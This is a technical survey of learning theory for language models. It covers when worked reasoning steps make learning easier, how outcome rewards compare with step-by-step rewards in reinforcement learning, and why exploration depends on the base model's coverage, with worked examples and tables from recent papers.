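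In public-key cryptography, anyone can use the public key to encrypt bits of their choice, so an attacker can produce unlimited examples of encrypted bits paired with the originals. If a small threshold circuit can decrypt the bits, a fast learner for such circuits could learn to decrypt from these examples, which would break the encryption.

Joshi and colleagues extend this argument to chains by showing that a single threshold rule, applied repeatedly, can imitate any such circuit. A fixed and fast procedure rewrites the circuit's input as a longer, padded prompt, and successive steps of the chain then compute the circuit's gates. Every step uses the same weights, so without the padding, the weights meant for one gate could interfere with another. A fast method for learning chains could therefore be used to learn these circuits quickly too.

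In a much more general positive result, Joshi and colleagues also construct a class of next-token rules that can carry out any computer program. With the steps shown, a learner can find the right rule in time polynomial in the program's running time, and the number of examples it needs depends mainly on the program's length. They represent a program as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that has a list of internal states and reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. A machine with 100 states and three symbols has a table of 300 instructions even if it runs for a billion steps, and each step of a complete record shows one of those instructions in use.

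Seeing the steps can make learning computationally easier without greatly reducing the number of examples needed. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies a learner that receives prompts one at a time from an opponent and tries to minimize its mistakes. For linear thresholds, the best achievable worst-case number of mistakes is on the order of d², whether or not the learner sees the steps and regardless of the chain's length.

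### Parity with a running total

A hidden parity is easy to find when the learner sees running parities. Suppose the parity depends on 20 of 100 positions, and each label also includes the running parity after every relevant position, read from left to right. The first running parity equals the input at the first relevant position. An irrelevant position matches it half the time, so a few examples are enough to find the right one. Each later running parity differs from the one before it exactly when the relevant position just added contains a 1, so the learner can find the remaining positions in the same way.

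The learner therefore tests about 100 candidate positions at each of 20 steps, or 2,000 in total, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check 5 × 10^20 subsets. With 20 correctly labelled examples, the chance that an irrelevant position passes any of these tests is at most about 0.2%.

This method also tolerates errors. If 10% of the shown bits are wrong at random, two successive bits still give the right value for the next relevant position 82% of the time, compared with 50% for an irrelevant one. A few hundred examples are enough to distinguish the two reliably, even with 1,000 positions, 500 of them relevant, and so half a million comparisons. Errors don't build up as they do in Gaussian elimination, because each step combines only two labels.

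Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that gradient descent can use similar steps arranged in a tree. With 32 relevant bits, the first 16 steps give the parities of pairs of bits, the next eight give the parities of pairs of those results, and so on up to the final answer at step 31. A small transformer has to learn which two earlier items each step combines.

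In their main positive result, training uses teacher forcing, which gives the network the correct earlier steps when it predicts the next one. With somewhat more than d² examples of d bits each, a single large gradient update is enough to learn any such parity. The network starts by giving equal weight to all earlier items. Each bit is written as +1 or −1, so multiplying bits gives their parity. The gradient for a step depends on the product of its correct value and a pair of earlier items, averaged over the examples for each pair. This product is always 1 for the right pair and averages close to zero for other pairs, so the update strengthens the connections to the right pair and barely changes the others.

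Kim and Suzuki also prove that training on final answers can fail. Their result covers any network that learns only from averaged gradients, provided the gradients aren't too large and the number of relevant positions is a fixed share of d. With exponentially many examples, an exponentially small error in each gradient can keep the network from doing better than guessing through any polynomial number of updates. An adversary chooses these errors in the proof, so it doesn't show that ordinary rounding errors would have the same effect.

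The result is much weaker with a polynomial number of examples, because different parities are then slightly correlated by chance and the gradients could contain a little information about the target. In one of Kim and Suzuki's comparisons, training on final answers needs more than about d^(c/4) gradients when there are at least d^(11+c) examples. For 64 bits and c = 1, ignoring constants, that is about three gradients instead of one, with 5 × 10^21 examples.

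Kim and Suzuki's experiments show a much clearer difference. They trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 examples, each with 64 bits, 32 of them relevant. Training on final answers made almost no progress, while training on the steps with teacher forcing solved the problem. When the network instead had to build on its own earlier steps during training, its errors accumulated, and its final answers never improved even though many of its steps did. Kim and Suzuki fixed this with a filter that switches off later steps until the earlier ones become informative.

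The networks' design made the task considerably easier. A fixed component already computed the parity of any two bits, and the number of steps was built in, so training only had to find which items to combine.

### Measuring what a trace adds

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much the steps, or trace, help a learner reject wrong rules. For each rule that gets more than a fraction ε of final answers wrong, let a be the probability that it produces both the same steps and the same answer as the correct rule on a random prompt. The CoT information I is the smallest value of −log(a) among these rules, so it is set by the wrong rule that is hardest to tell apart from the correct one.

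A wrong rule survives one example with probability at most e^(−I). The proof for ordinary labels then carries over, and for a finite class H the number of examples that suffices is

(log|H| + log(1/δ)) / I.

With final answers alone, ε replaces I. If there are 2^1000 rules and the learner wants an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence, it needs at most about 70,000 final answers. If every rule with an error above 1% produces different steps from the correct rule on at least half of all prompts, I is at least log 2, or 0.69. About 1,000 worked solutions are then enough, so each one replaces about 69 final answers.

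If some rule in the class reproduces the correct steps, including them can't increase the number of examples needed, because I is never less than ε. Steps that have nothing to do with the answer don't reduce that number. If every trace reveals the whole rule, as with the secret table, I is infinite and one example is enough. Altabaa and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that a learner can't avoid the dependence on I.

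CoT information measures only the saving in examples, so it can miss the computational benefit completely. In the parity example, a wrong subset might replace just one position in the right subset with another. The two rules then produce the same chain whenever the bits at those two positions are equal, which is half the time, so I is log 2. Any two different parities also give different final answers half the time, so the final answers alone provide just as much information by this measure. The running total doesn't reduce the worst-case number of examples, but it makes the right subset easy to find.

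Steps can also do harm when no rule in the class can reproduce them. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which some rule gets every answer right, but every rule gets the steps wrong on every prompt. A learner that judges rules by whether they match the whole solution would rate them all equally bad and could pick any of them. It could find the right rule from the answers alone. A small model that can't imitate an expert's detailed reasoning may have a milder version of this problem.

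### Correct solutions in different styles

All these positive results assume that the solutions come from one source. Real training sets often combine several. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, cite MathInstruct, which mixes explanations in ordinary language with solutions written as computer programs. They prove that learning can become hard again with just two sources, even if every step and answer is correct and the learner knows who wrote each solution.

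For example, suppose the prompts are numbers from 0 to 49, and the right answer is "yes" for 10–19 and 30–39 and "no" otherwise. One source checks whether the number avoids each of the three gaps (below 10, 20–29, and 40 or above). The other checks whether it lies in each of the two intervals. When the answer is "yes", the first source always reports that the number avoided all three gaps. When the answer is "no", the second always reports that the number was in neither interval. If the first source solves only the "yes" questions and the second only the "no" questions, a learner that already has the answers could write all the steps itself, so the steps give it no new information.

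Intervals like these are easy to learn from answers. But in the proof, the answers come from the decryption function of a cryptosystem, which also has an interval structure, so a fast learner would break the cryptosystem. The chains show the results of the corresponding checks. If the first source had also solved some "no" questions, its steps would have shown which gap each number fell into.

The difficulty depends on how the questions are divided between the sources. If the learner can quickly tell which source would have answered a question, it can train a separate predictor on each source and use the matching predictor for each new question. The proof rules this out by making the source as hard to predict as the answer.

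Even then, a learner can efficiently produce one candidate solution per source, and with enough examples one of the candidates will almost always be correct. This guarantee is nearly useless in the interval example, because the two candidates could be "yes" and "no". It is more useful when a solution is long and someone can check it, since checking two candidate proofs is far easier than searching through all possible proofs.

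A second theorem concerns solutions from sources chosen at random for each question, with no record of which source wrote which solution. Suppose the sources all check the same intervals but start at different points in the list. When the answer is "yes", exactly one check succeeds, and it appears at a random place in the solution. A learner that has the final answers could again generate such steps itself. The number of sources this proof needs grows slowly with the size of the problem, and Joshi, Magen and colleagues only conjecture that two are enough.

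Filtering solves this second problem. A learner that can pick out the solutions from one source has an ordinary training set, on which fast methods work. If five sources are equally common, it needs to collect about five times as many solutions and can discard those from the other four. Practitioners often standardise solutions too. NuminaMath-CoT puts solutions from many places into a uniform format, and Llama 3's data pipeline used a model to score code for style as well as correctness. These practices fit the theorem, but they could also help in other ways, such as by removing unclear explanations.

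A learner that can choose which questions to have solved can use solutions from different sources. In the method of Joshi, Magen and colleagues, the learner starts with the final answers to many questions and requests worked solutions to a small batch of them. A single source must solve the whole batch, but an adversary may choose a different source for each batch. The learner fits a predictor to the batch, tests it on the final answers, and makes the questions the predictor got wrong more likely to appear in the next batch. A weighted vote of the predictors reaches any desired accuracy. The batch size doesn't depend on that accuracy, and the number of batches grows only slowly as the target error shrinks. This avoids the problem in the interval example, because a source can no longer answer only the questions on which its steps are uninformative.

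### How far the theory describes language models

Language models usually choose each token at random from a probability distribution, but the rules in these theorems are deterministic. Joshi, Magen and colleagues argue that this difference matters little for their hardness results, because a deterministic rule is a special case of a random one. The theorems also assume a single correct output, which is more restrictive. Hanneke and colleagues note that a theorem can have several valid proofs and a realistic theory would have to accept any of them.

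The theory also assumes that no steps are missing. People who write solutions skip what they find obvious and leave out their false starts. If the parity labels showed only every fifth running total, the learner would have to find five positions between one total and the next, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five out of 100. If they showed only every tenth total, there would be about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten positions. A solution with large gaps may therefore be little better than a final answer, even if everything in it is correct. Joshi, Magen and colleagues leave learning from incomplete solutions as an open problem.

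Even with complete solutions, the guarantee of fast learning depends on a fast method for fitting a next-token predictor. Linear programming provides one for threshold rules. No method is guaranteed to fit transformers quickly in the worst case, although training them on consistent worked solutions seems to work well in practice.

The hardness results, like the earlier reductions, prove only that some targets are hard, in this case those built from a cryptosystem. Pretraining data includes many derivations and worked solutions, so a pretrained model may already be able to produce most of the steps it needs. Training such a model on final answers can succeed without contradicting these theorems.

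## Are scores for each step better than one score at the end?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own steps and gets a score as feedback. An outcome reward is one score for the whole attempt, while step rewards (also called process supervision) score each step separately. Step rewards take more work, because someone or something has to judge every step. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends largely on how hard it is to tell from final scores which steps were responsible for the result, a problem called credit assignment.

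### One mistake in 20 steps

Suppose a model solves problems in 20 steps, gets each step right 95% of the time, and succeeds only if every step is right. Its pass rate is 0.95^20, or 36%. If its only mistake in an attempt is at step 7, a marker who scores each step can mark that step wrong. An outcome reward gives the whole attempt zero, and a simple policy gradient method then makes all 20 steps less likely. Failed attempts contain about 1.6 mistakes on average, so about 18 of the 20 steps made less likely were right.

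Mistakes in individual steps do show up in the final scores over many attempts. Attempts succeed 38% of the time when step 7 is right and never when it is wrong. The scores for the 20 steps carry only about six times as much information as the final score (5.7 bits against 0.94).

Outcome rewards seem to require exponentially more data than scores for each step, because the number of possible attempts grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a task has 20 steps and there are two ways to take each one, there are 2^20, or about a million, different attempts. A final score is direct evidence about only one of them, so it seems that you can't predict the score of a new combination without trying it.

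But suppose the final score is the sum of 20 hidden step scores, each of which depends only on the option chosen at that step. There are 21 unknowns: the total for some reference attempt, and the effect of switching each of the 20 choices. Every attempt gives one linear equation, so 21 sufficiently varied attempts determine the scores of all million combinations. If the step scores were visible, two attempts that made opposite choices at every step would be enough.

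The number of attempts needed also depends on the algorithm. A learner could estimate the effect of one choice by comparing the average totals with and without it, which treats the other 19 choices as noise. If all the effects are the same size, the learner needs about 300 attempts before the standard error falls to a quarter of the effect, compared with 21 attempts if it solves the equations.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

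Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version of this result for offline learning, where the learner has only a fixed set of recorded attempts. Each attempt passes through H states, and the model takes one action in each. The recording includes the states, the actions and the total reward, but not the reward for each step. The total is the sum of the step rewards and lies between 0 and 1. Their method has four steps.

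1. Split the recorded attempts into two halves.
2. From a class of candidate reward functions, choose the one whose step rewards, added up along each attempt in the first half, have the smallest squared differences from the recorded totals.
3. Use this function to write a reward beside every step in the second half.
4. Give the result to any offline algorithm designed for step rewards.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rewards r̂ satisfy the following bound for every policy π:

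|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

J(π) is the true average total reward of π, and J_r̂(π) is its average total reward under the learned rewards. |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and n is the number of recorded attempts. C measures how well the recordings cover single steps. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of the probability that π reaches the state and takes the action to the probability that the recording policy does.

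If the recording policy chose at random between two options at each step, a policy that always takes the same options has C = 2, however many steps there are. Earlier analyses typically relied on the same ratio for whole attempts, which is 2^H for attempts of H steps. Solving the bound for n shows that the number of attempts needed grows with H³ × C rather than with the ratio for whole attempts.

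| Steps | H³ × C, using coverage of single steps | 2^H, using coverage of whole attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 16,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 128,000 | 1.1 trillion |
| 100 | 2 million | 1.3 × 10^30 |

(Both columns leave out the constant and the factor log(|R|/δ)/ε², where ε is the allowed error.)

The final policy's guarantee depends on the worst C among all the policies the learner might choose. Jia and colleagues also give a version that evaluates each policy under the least favourable model still consistent with the data, which needs good coverage only of the best policy.

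A polynomial factor can still be large. For one algorithm that Jia and colleagues adapted, the guarantee with outcome rewards requires about H³ times as many attempts as the guarantee with step rewards, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about 8,000 times as many. They suspect that the factor comes from the central lemma of their proof, and leave open whether it is necessary.

The method also works with preferences between pairs of attempts, but the bound on the number of comparisons then grows exponentially with the range of total rewards. Increasing the range from 1 to 3 multiplies the bound by about 27,000. If one attempt is far better than another, people almost always prefer it, so their choices reveal little about the size of the difference.

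### Why coverage of single steps is enough

Least squares makes the errors in the learned step rewards nearly cancel over a recorded attempt, but the individual errors could be large. Suppose the learned reward is 0.5 too high for an action at step 3 and 0.5 too low for an action at step 9. A new policy that kept the first action and replaced the second might then look 0.5 better than it is.

The proof rules this out by looking at states that many recorded attempts share. Suppose some attempts reach a state at step 6 through the overrated action, which adds an error of 0.5, and others reach it without any error. What happens afterwards depends only on the state, not on how the attempt got there. The later steps therefore can't cancel an error of 0.5 for the first group and an error of zero for the second, so some of the predicted totals would be visibly wrong.

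The totals can all be right only if every common route into the state builds up nearly the same error and every common route out cancels it. The errors then also cancel for a new policy that combines these routes differently. The remaining ambiguity is a form of potential shaping, so it doesn't change which policy is best. States where the errors don't cancel must be rare in the recordings, and a new policy can visit them at most C times as often.

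This argument requires different attempts to pass through the same states. In a language model, the state is usually the whole text so far, so two attempts never share a state again once they differ by a single token. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then becomes coverage of whole attempts. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, also places long reasoning chains outside the range of their theorem, because C grows exponentially with length. This doesn't by itself favour step rewards, because their standard guarantees depend on the same C. The theorem could be useful again if a learner could treat different texts as one state whenever they represent the same partial solution.

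The other important assumption is that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. If a marker gives one point for each correct step, the model in the 20-step example earns 19 points on average but gets the whole solution right only 36% of the time. Emadi points out that a system trained to maximise such a sum can learn to write solutions that are mostly correct but still invalid. Jia and colleagues' framework can describe a pass/fail result by putting the entire reward on the last step, but the step rewards then give no information beyond the outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't compare a pass/fail outcome with a teacher's ticks and crosses on each step.

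### Advantages as step rewards

A developer can produce useful step rewards without a teacher by having a model finish partial solutions. A policy μ writes many continuations from any point in an attempt, and the share that succeeds estimates the chance of success from there. The value V of a state is the expected total reward from that state onwards under μ. The Q-function gives the expected total reward if the model first takes a particular action and μ then takes over. The advantage, Q − V, is how much the action improves on what μ would achieve on average.

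In the 20-step example, let μ be the model itself. Its chance of success is 36% at the start and rises to 49% after six correct steps. The mistake at step 7 reduces it to zero, where it stays. The advantages of the first six steps therefore add up to +0.13, the advantage of step 7 is −0.49, and the remaining steps have zero advantage. The sum is −0.36, which is the outcome (zero) minus the chance of success at the start.

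Jia and colleagues prove that using advantages as step rewards works in general. If the step rewards are the advantages of a policy μ, the average total for any policy π is J(π) − J(μ). J(μ) doesn't depend on π, so the best policy stays the same whatever μ is. Small errors in the estimated advantages do limited damage if the estimates cover the steps that new policies take.

Q-functions don't have this property, because they count the same prospect of success again at every step. The failed attempt in the example would receive about 2.6 points for its first six steps. Jia and colleagues give a small problem in which this repeated counting leads to the wrong policy. The first action earns nothing and leads to room b or room c. The options earn 1 or 0 in room b, and 2/3 or 1/2 in room c. The policy μ goes to b and would choose the worse option in either room.

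| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room b, then the better option | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Room c, then the better option | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner trained on the Q-values goes to room c and loses a third of the achievable reward, while one trained on the advantages goes to room b.

Estimating advantages takes many continuations. With 16 per step, a 20-step attempt needs 320, and each estimated chance of success can still have a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a mistake that lowers the chance of success by 49 points, but not the 2.6-point gain from getting step 7 right. The choice of μ also matters. If μ fails from every position, all the advantages before the last step are zero, which leaves the learner with only an outcome reward.

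### When adding up the scores destroys the signal

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own attempts. It gives a problem with only two steps in which learning from outcome rewards takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards.

The learner has a list of N directions in d-dimensional space and must find the one, v, that earns the highest reward. Its first action picks a direction a, which also becomes the state at the second step. Let x be the inner product of a and v. It equals 1 if the choice is right and is at most 2/3 otherwise. The average rewards are

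first step: (1 + x + max(0, x − 2/3)) / 3

second step: (1 − x) / 3.

The second reward measures how well the guess aligns with v. Because x is a linear function of the d coordinates of v, a learner can measure x for a modest number of directions and calculate it for the others. The rewards are noisy, but known methods get within α of the best policy in about d²/α² attempts.

The two terms in x cancel in the total. The average total is 7/9 for the right direction and 2/3 for every other direction, so a wrong guess close to the right direction scores the same as one far from it, as with the yes/no lock. The construction can have as many as 1.5^(d/2) directions. For d = 100, that is about 640 million, while d² is 10,000. The lower bound holds for every learner, however much computation it uses.

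This result is consistent with the earlier theorem, and outcome rewards can work online as well as offline. Chen and colleagues also give an online method that learns from outcome rewards. It needs a number of attempts proportional to H³ × C_cov, about H times as many as a comparable method needs with step rewards. Here C_cov, the coverability, is the best worst-case C that any single distribution of steps can achieve against all the policies under consideration. The method assumes that the candidate reward and value functions include the true ones and satisfy a further technical condition.

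In the hard problem, N policies lead to N different states, so no distribution can cover them all with C below N. Step rewards make the problem easy because their linear structure lets the learner draw conclusions about directions it has never tried. The same gap between step rewards and a single final score would appear offline if the recordings contained random guesses.

| | Outcome rewards cost a polynomial factor | Outcome rewards can cost an exponential factor |
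| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage of single steps | Good, offline or online | Poor for some policy, whatever the learner does |
| Why step rewards are enough | The attempts cover the relevant steps | Each step's reward has a simple structure |
| Effect of adding up the rewards | Coverage stays the same | The structure can cancel out |

Online learning adds a difficulty because the learner's choices determine what data it sees. Suppose the first step always earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for option A or 0.19 for option B. A wrong reward function assigns 0 to the first step, 0.38 to A and 0.39 to B. The true rewards and the wrong function both give a total of 0.39 for option B. A learner that adopts the wrong function will rank B first, keep choosing it, and see 0.39 every time. It never tries A, which would earn 0.40. Chen and colleagues use a problem of this kind to show that fitting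 the rewards first and planning afterwards, as in the offline method, can fail forever.

Chen and colleagues' own method chooses reward and value functions together and favours optimistic combinations, so it keeps testing options that might be better. It follows its current policy for the first h steps, switches to a fixed policy for the rest, and repeats this for every h. However, each round requires a search over all combinations of candidate functions, which they describe as computationally inefficient. They also have a simpler method for problems where the effects of actions aren't random, but the theorems bound the number of attempts, not the computing time.

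### Step judgements from outcome labels

Jia and colleagues trace practical interest in step rewards to experiments on mathematical reasoning by Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023. These experiments encouraged developers to spend heavily on human labels for individual steps. Later systems derived step scores from outcomes or, like DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, learned directly from outcomes.

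*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can learn to judge steps without step labels. The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons about it in writing, marks each step as right or wrong, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step marks. Fan and colleagues expected the step marks to improve anyway, because a model that checks the steps carefully is more likely to reach the right verdict.

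They trained on 3,200 solutions labelled only as correct or incorrect and tested on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step or say that there is none. These are the average scores out of 100.

| Judge | Feedback used to train it as a judge | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| The same model, trained by Fan and colleagues | 3,200 outcome labels | 85.2 |
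| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.8 |
| The same model, trained by Fan and colleagues | 3,200 outcome labels | 77.7 |
| The same model, trained with an earlier method (ImplicitPRM) | 3,200 outcome labels | 26.7 |
| The same model, trained with ImplicitPRM | 197,000 outcome labels | 41.5 |
| The same model, trained with SCAN | Step labels estimated from continuations | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels | 56.5 |
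| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Estimated step labels and labels from a stronger model | 78.3 |

The two methods that trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 3,200 outcome labels have scores that differ by 51 points, even though they used the same kind and amount of feedback. Much of the difference comes from letting the model reason before it judges, which gives it a score of 63.8 even before training. When Fan and colleagues removed the written reasoning and asked only for labels, the model started at 47.5 and training raised its score by just 0.7 points.

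Estimated step labels can also be wrong no matter how many continuations are sampled. A capable model may notice a mistake and recover from it, so a wrong step can still lead to many correct answers. Fan and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate a step's quality from what follows it.

They support their approach with a lower bound on how much information the written reasoning contains about the correct step labels. The bound is the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, minus the entropy of the verdict's error rate, minus any uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. If the outcome starts as a coin flip, the verdict is wrong 10% of the time and the step labels settle the outcome, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits. The bound can never exceed one bit, but finding the first error in a 20-step solution can take more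 than four. So the theory explains why the reasoning must contain some information about the steps, but it doesn't explain why the trained judge is so good at locating errors, an ability the model probably mostly had already.

Training helped less in other tests. On tasks where an agent uses tools, it raised the thinking model's accuracy at finding the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to failures that have no clearly wrong step, such as an agent that never looks for the evidence it needs. When the judge had to pick the best of eight answers to mathematics problems, training raised its accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.3%, while a perfect judge would have reached 78.1%.

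With a weaker starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the verdicts kept improving, but the step judgements improved at first and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model learned to predict the outcome without checking every step. A version of the same model first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both.

### How much of the difference is statistical?

Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step rewards probably comes from the limitations of current algorithms. This is plausible when the outcome reflects the quality of every step and the attempts cover the important steps well. A method that gives every step in an attempt the same credit wastes information in the outcome. Two models trained on the same kind of feedback to judge solutions differed by 51 points, which shows how much the method can matter. But the experiment didn't train models to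 write solutions, so it doesn't measure how much a solver would gain from step rewards.

Step rewards have a statistical advantage when they contain information that the outcome lacks, such as whether a right answer came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess. Chen and colleagues prove an exponential gap that is also statistical, but it depends on an exact cancellation between steps that seems unlikely to arise by accident. For long texts in which no two attempts share a state, the theory doesn't establish how large the difference is.

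A developer who cares only about the final answer therefore has good reason to try better credit assignment before paying for step labels. If the reasoning itself must be sound, as in a proof or a safety assessment, someone has to check the steps.

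## Why does learning from rewards depend on the starting model?

A learner needs a successful attempt before it can improve, however well it divides credit among the steps, because a batch containing only failures leaves the model unchanged. Exploration is the part of reinforcement learning that decides which responses to try, and how much of it a learner needs depends heavily on how often the starting model already writes a good response.

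### The coverage coefficient

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts the samples, or responses, drawn from the model separately from the rewards. Each reward requires a checker or a human marker to score a response. A learner can draw many responses and have only a few of them scored.

The learner's goal is a policy π that earns high rewards without moving too far from the base model π_ref, the pretrained model from which training starts. It tries to maximise

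J(π) − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where J is the average reward and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved. As in RLHF, the best policy by this standard, π*, multiplies the base model's probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales.

The coverage coefficient C_cov is the largest value of

π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

over all prompts x and responses y. If π* writes a certain proof half the time and the base model writes it once in two million attempts, the ratio is a million. C_cov is roughly the number of samples it takes to meet a good response by chance. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, it can't exceed e^(R_max/β), the largest factor by which π* can multiply a probability.

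The theorems concern a simple class of policies called linear softmax. Each response has d numerical features, and a policy multiplies the base model's probability by e^(score/β), where the score is a weighted sum of the features. This is roughly what happens when training changes only the last layer of a language model. A learner that knows the right weights can compare the rewards of any two responses to the same prompt.

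### Few rewards but many samples

Most training methods explore passively, scoring whatever the current policy writes. Foster and colleagues cite a proof that online DPO, a common example, can need about min(C_cov, e^(R_max/β)) rewards.

Active exploration looks for responses whose rewards would be informative. An earlier algorithm called XPO does this with a bonus that encourages the model to try new things. To come within ε of the best policy with probability 1 − δ, it needs only about

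d² × log(1/δ) / ε²

rewards, whatever the coverage. It can manage with so few because each reward is a noisy linear equation in the same d weights, so a varied set of responses determines them all.

A learner can only request a reward for a response it already has, and it has to get that response from a model. Suppose that d = 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, R_max/β = 30 and C_cov = 10^12. Ignoring constants, active exploration needs about 30,000 rewards, but drawing a good response by chance takes about 10^12 samples.

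Foster and colleagues prove that when d is large, any algorithm in their framework needs at least about min(C_cov, e^(R_max/β)) samples, unless it scores at least an eighth of all possible responses. (The exponent in the exact bound is R_max/(2β).) The proof constructs a problem with a single good response, which is unknown to the learner and which the base model rarely writes. The learner can keep sampling from the base model until that response appears, or it can guess the weights and sample from the policy they define. But the guess has to point in almost exactly the right direction, and the number of directions grows exponentially with d.

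With only ten features, guessing is feasible because one of a million or two random directions would probably be close enough. The full theorem accounts for such searches with an extra term, e^(β²d/2), so it guarantees nothing in this example. The theorem does apply if R_max = 1, β = 0.01 and d is a million. Active exploration then needs about 3 × 10^14 rewards, and if C_cov is 10^20, every algorithm needs about 10^20 samples.

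### Exploring by filtering the base model's responses

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few rewards and a number of samples polynomial in C_cov.

1. Draw pairs of responses from the base model and compare their features. Pay for the two rewards only if the difference between the features points in a direction that earlier pairs cover poorly.
2. Estimate the weights by least squares from all the rewards so far.
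3. Draw more responses from the base model, and keep each with a probability proportional to e^(predicted reward/β). Treat the prediction as zero wherever the pairs from step 1 provide too little information.
4. Pay for the rewards of the responses it keeps, and return to step 2.

The feature space has only d independent directions, so the first step needs a limited number of rewards however many samples the learner draws. A developer can therefore use more computation to cover the features better without collecting more rewards. In the third step, the learner draws about C_cov samples for each response it keeps.

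The finished policy still answers by drawing samples from the base model and filtering them, so if C_cov is 10^12, each answer to a user can also take about 10^12 samples. The polynomial factors are large too. In the ten-feature example with R_max = 1, the bounds in the guarantee are about 800,000 rewards and 6 × 10^26 samples.

XPO tries to make the filtering unnecessary by using a better training objective, but nobody knows how to carry out its optimisation in polynomial time. Foster and colleagues prove that no method that explores only with linear softmax policies can be efficient in both rewards and computing time, even if "efficient" allows time polynomial in e^(R_max/β). Their proof assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time even for algorithms that make random choices.

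In the proof, each response stands for a set of conditions on some true/false variables, and the policy's weights stand for a choice of values for those variables. A policy nearly always produces a useless response unless its weights satisfy a large share of these sets, and finding such weights is a hard problem. SpannerSampling isn't restricted to policies of this form, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

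The algorithms depend on fixed features, but fully training a neural network changes the features as well as the weights. Foster and colleagues say the extension to nonlinear policies is perhaps the most important question they leave open. The lower bound also describes a worst case, where the responses the model often writes give no clue to the hidden one. In real problem sets, success on an easy problem can raise the pass rate on a harder one.

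### When exploration is harder than prediction

A learner that can try any action from any state may still be unable to find a good policy in a reasonable time. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) covers games with two or three possible moves in each state, where the value of every state and move under the best policy is a weighted sum of d known features. Earlier work had shown that the number of samples needed to find a good policy is at most polynomial in d. Kane and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless NP = RP. NP = RP would mean every problem whose solutions are easy to check can be solved quickly by an algorithm that makes random choices, which most computer scientists doubt.

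Their proof turns the 3-SAT puzzle into a game. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the aim is to make each variable true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each state of the game is one choice of values for all the variables, and the three available moves each flip one variable in an unsatisfied clause. At least one of these moves brings the player closer to the solution. Reaching the solution earns a large reward, while a player who runs out of time has only a tiny chance of a reward.

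A learner with unlimited computing power needs few samples in this game. It can choose values that satisfy every clause it has seen so far and look at the corresponding state. That state either is the solution or reveals a new clause, so with 400 clauses the learner finds the solution after at most about 400 looks. But choosing the values each time may require an exponential search.

Assuming the randomized exponential time hypothesis, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) prove a stronger bound in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*: the running time must grow roughly exponentially with the fourth root of d or of the length of the game, whichever is smaller. They also point out that if the rewards aren't random, the problem can be solved in time proportional to d times the length of the game. A fixed reward of one billionth is visible the first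 time a learner receives it and could reveal how close the learner came. A one-in-a-billion chance of a reward of 1 has the same average, but a learner will probably see only zeros in its first million tries.

These results assume that only the best policy has linear values. Fast algorithms exist if all policies have linear values and the learner can test any state in a simulator. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) examines the cases in between, where every policy in a given set has linear values. Karimi and Tan prove that coming close to the best policy in the set is NP-hard when the policies always take the action with the highest score. When the policies choose at random but favour higher scores, the same task takes exponential time under the same hypothesis as before. The problem can therefore be hard even when many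 policies have linear values.

Prediction is also hard in the worst case, but neural networks often do it well in practice, so it matters whether exploration is hard for reasons beyond prediction. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) compares the two directly. The agent receives complicated observations, such as camera images, each of which corresponds to one of a small number of hidden states. For any polynomial factor, the paper constructs environments in which learning to reach all the states takes longer, by at least that factor, than learning to predict labels from the observations. The proof assumes a version of the hardness of noisy parity, in which the time to learn a parity when a share 1/2 − δ of the labels are wrong grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ.

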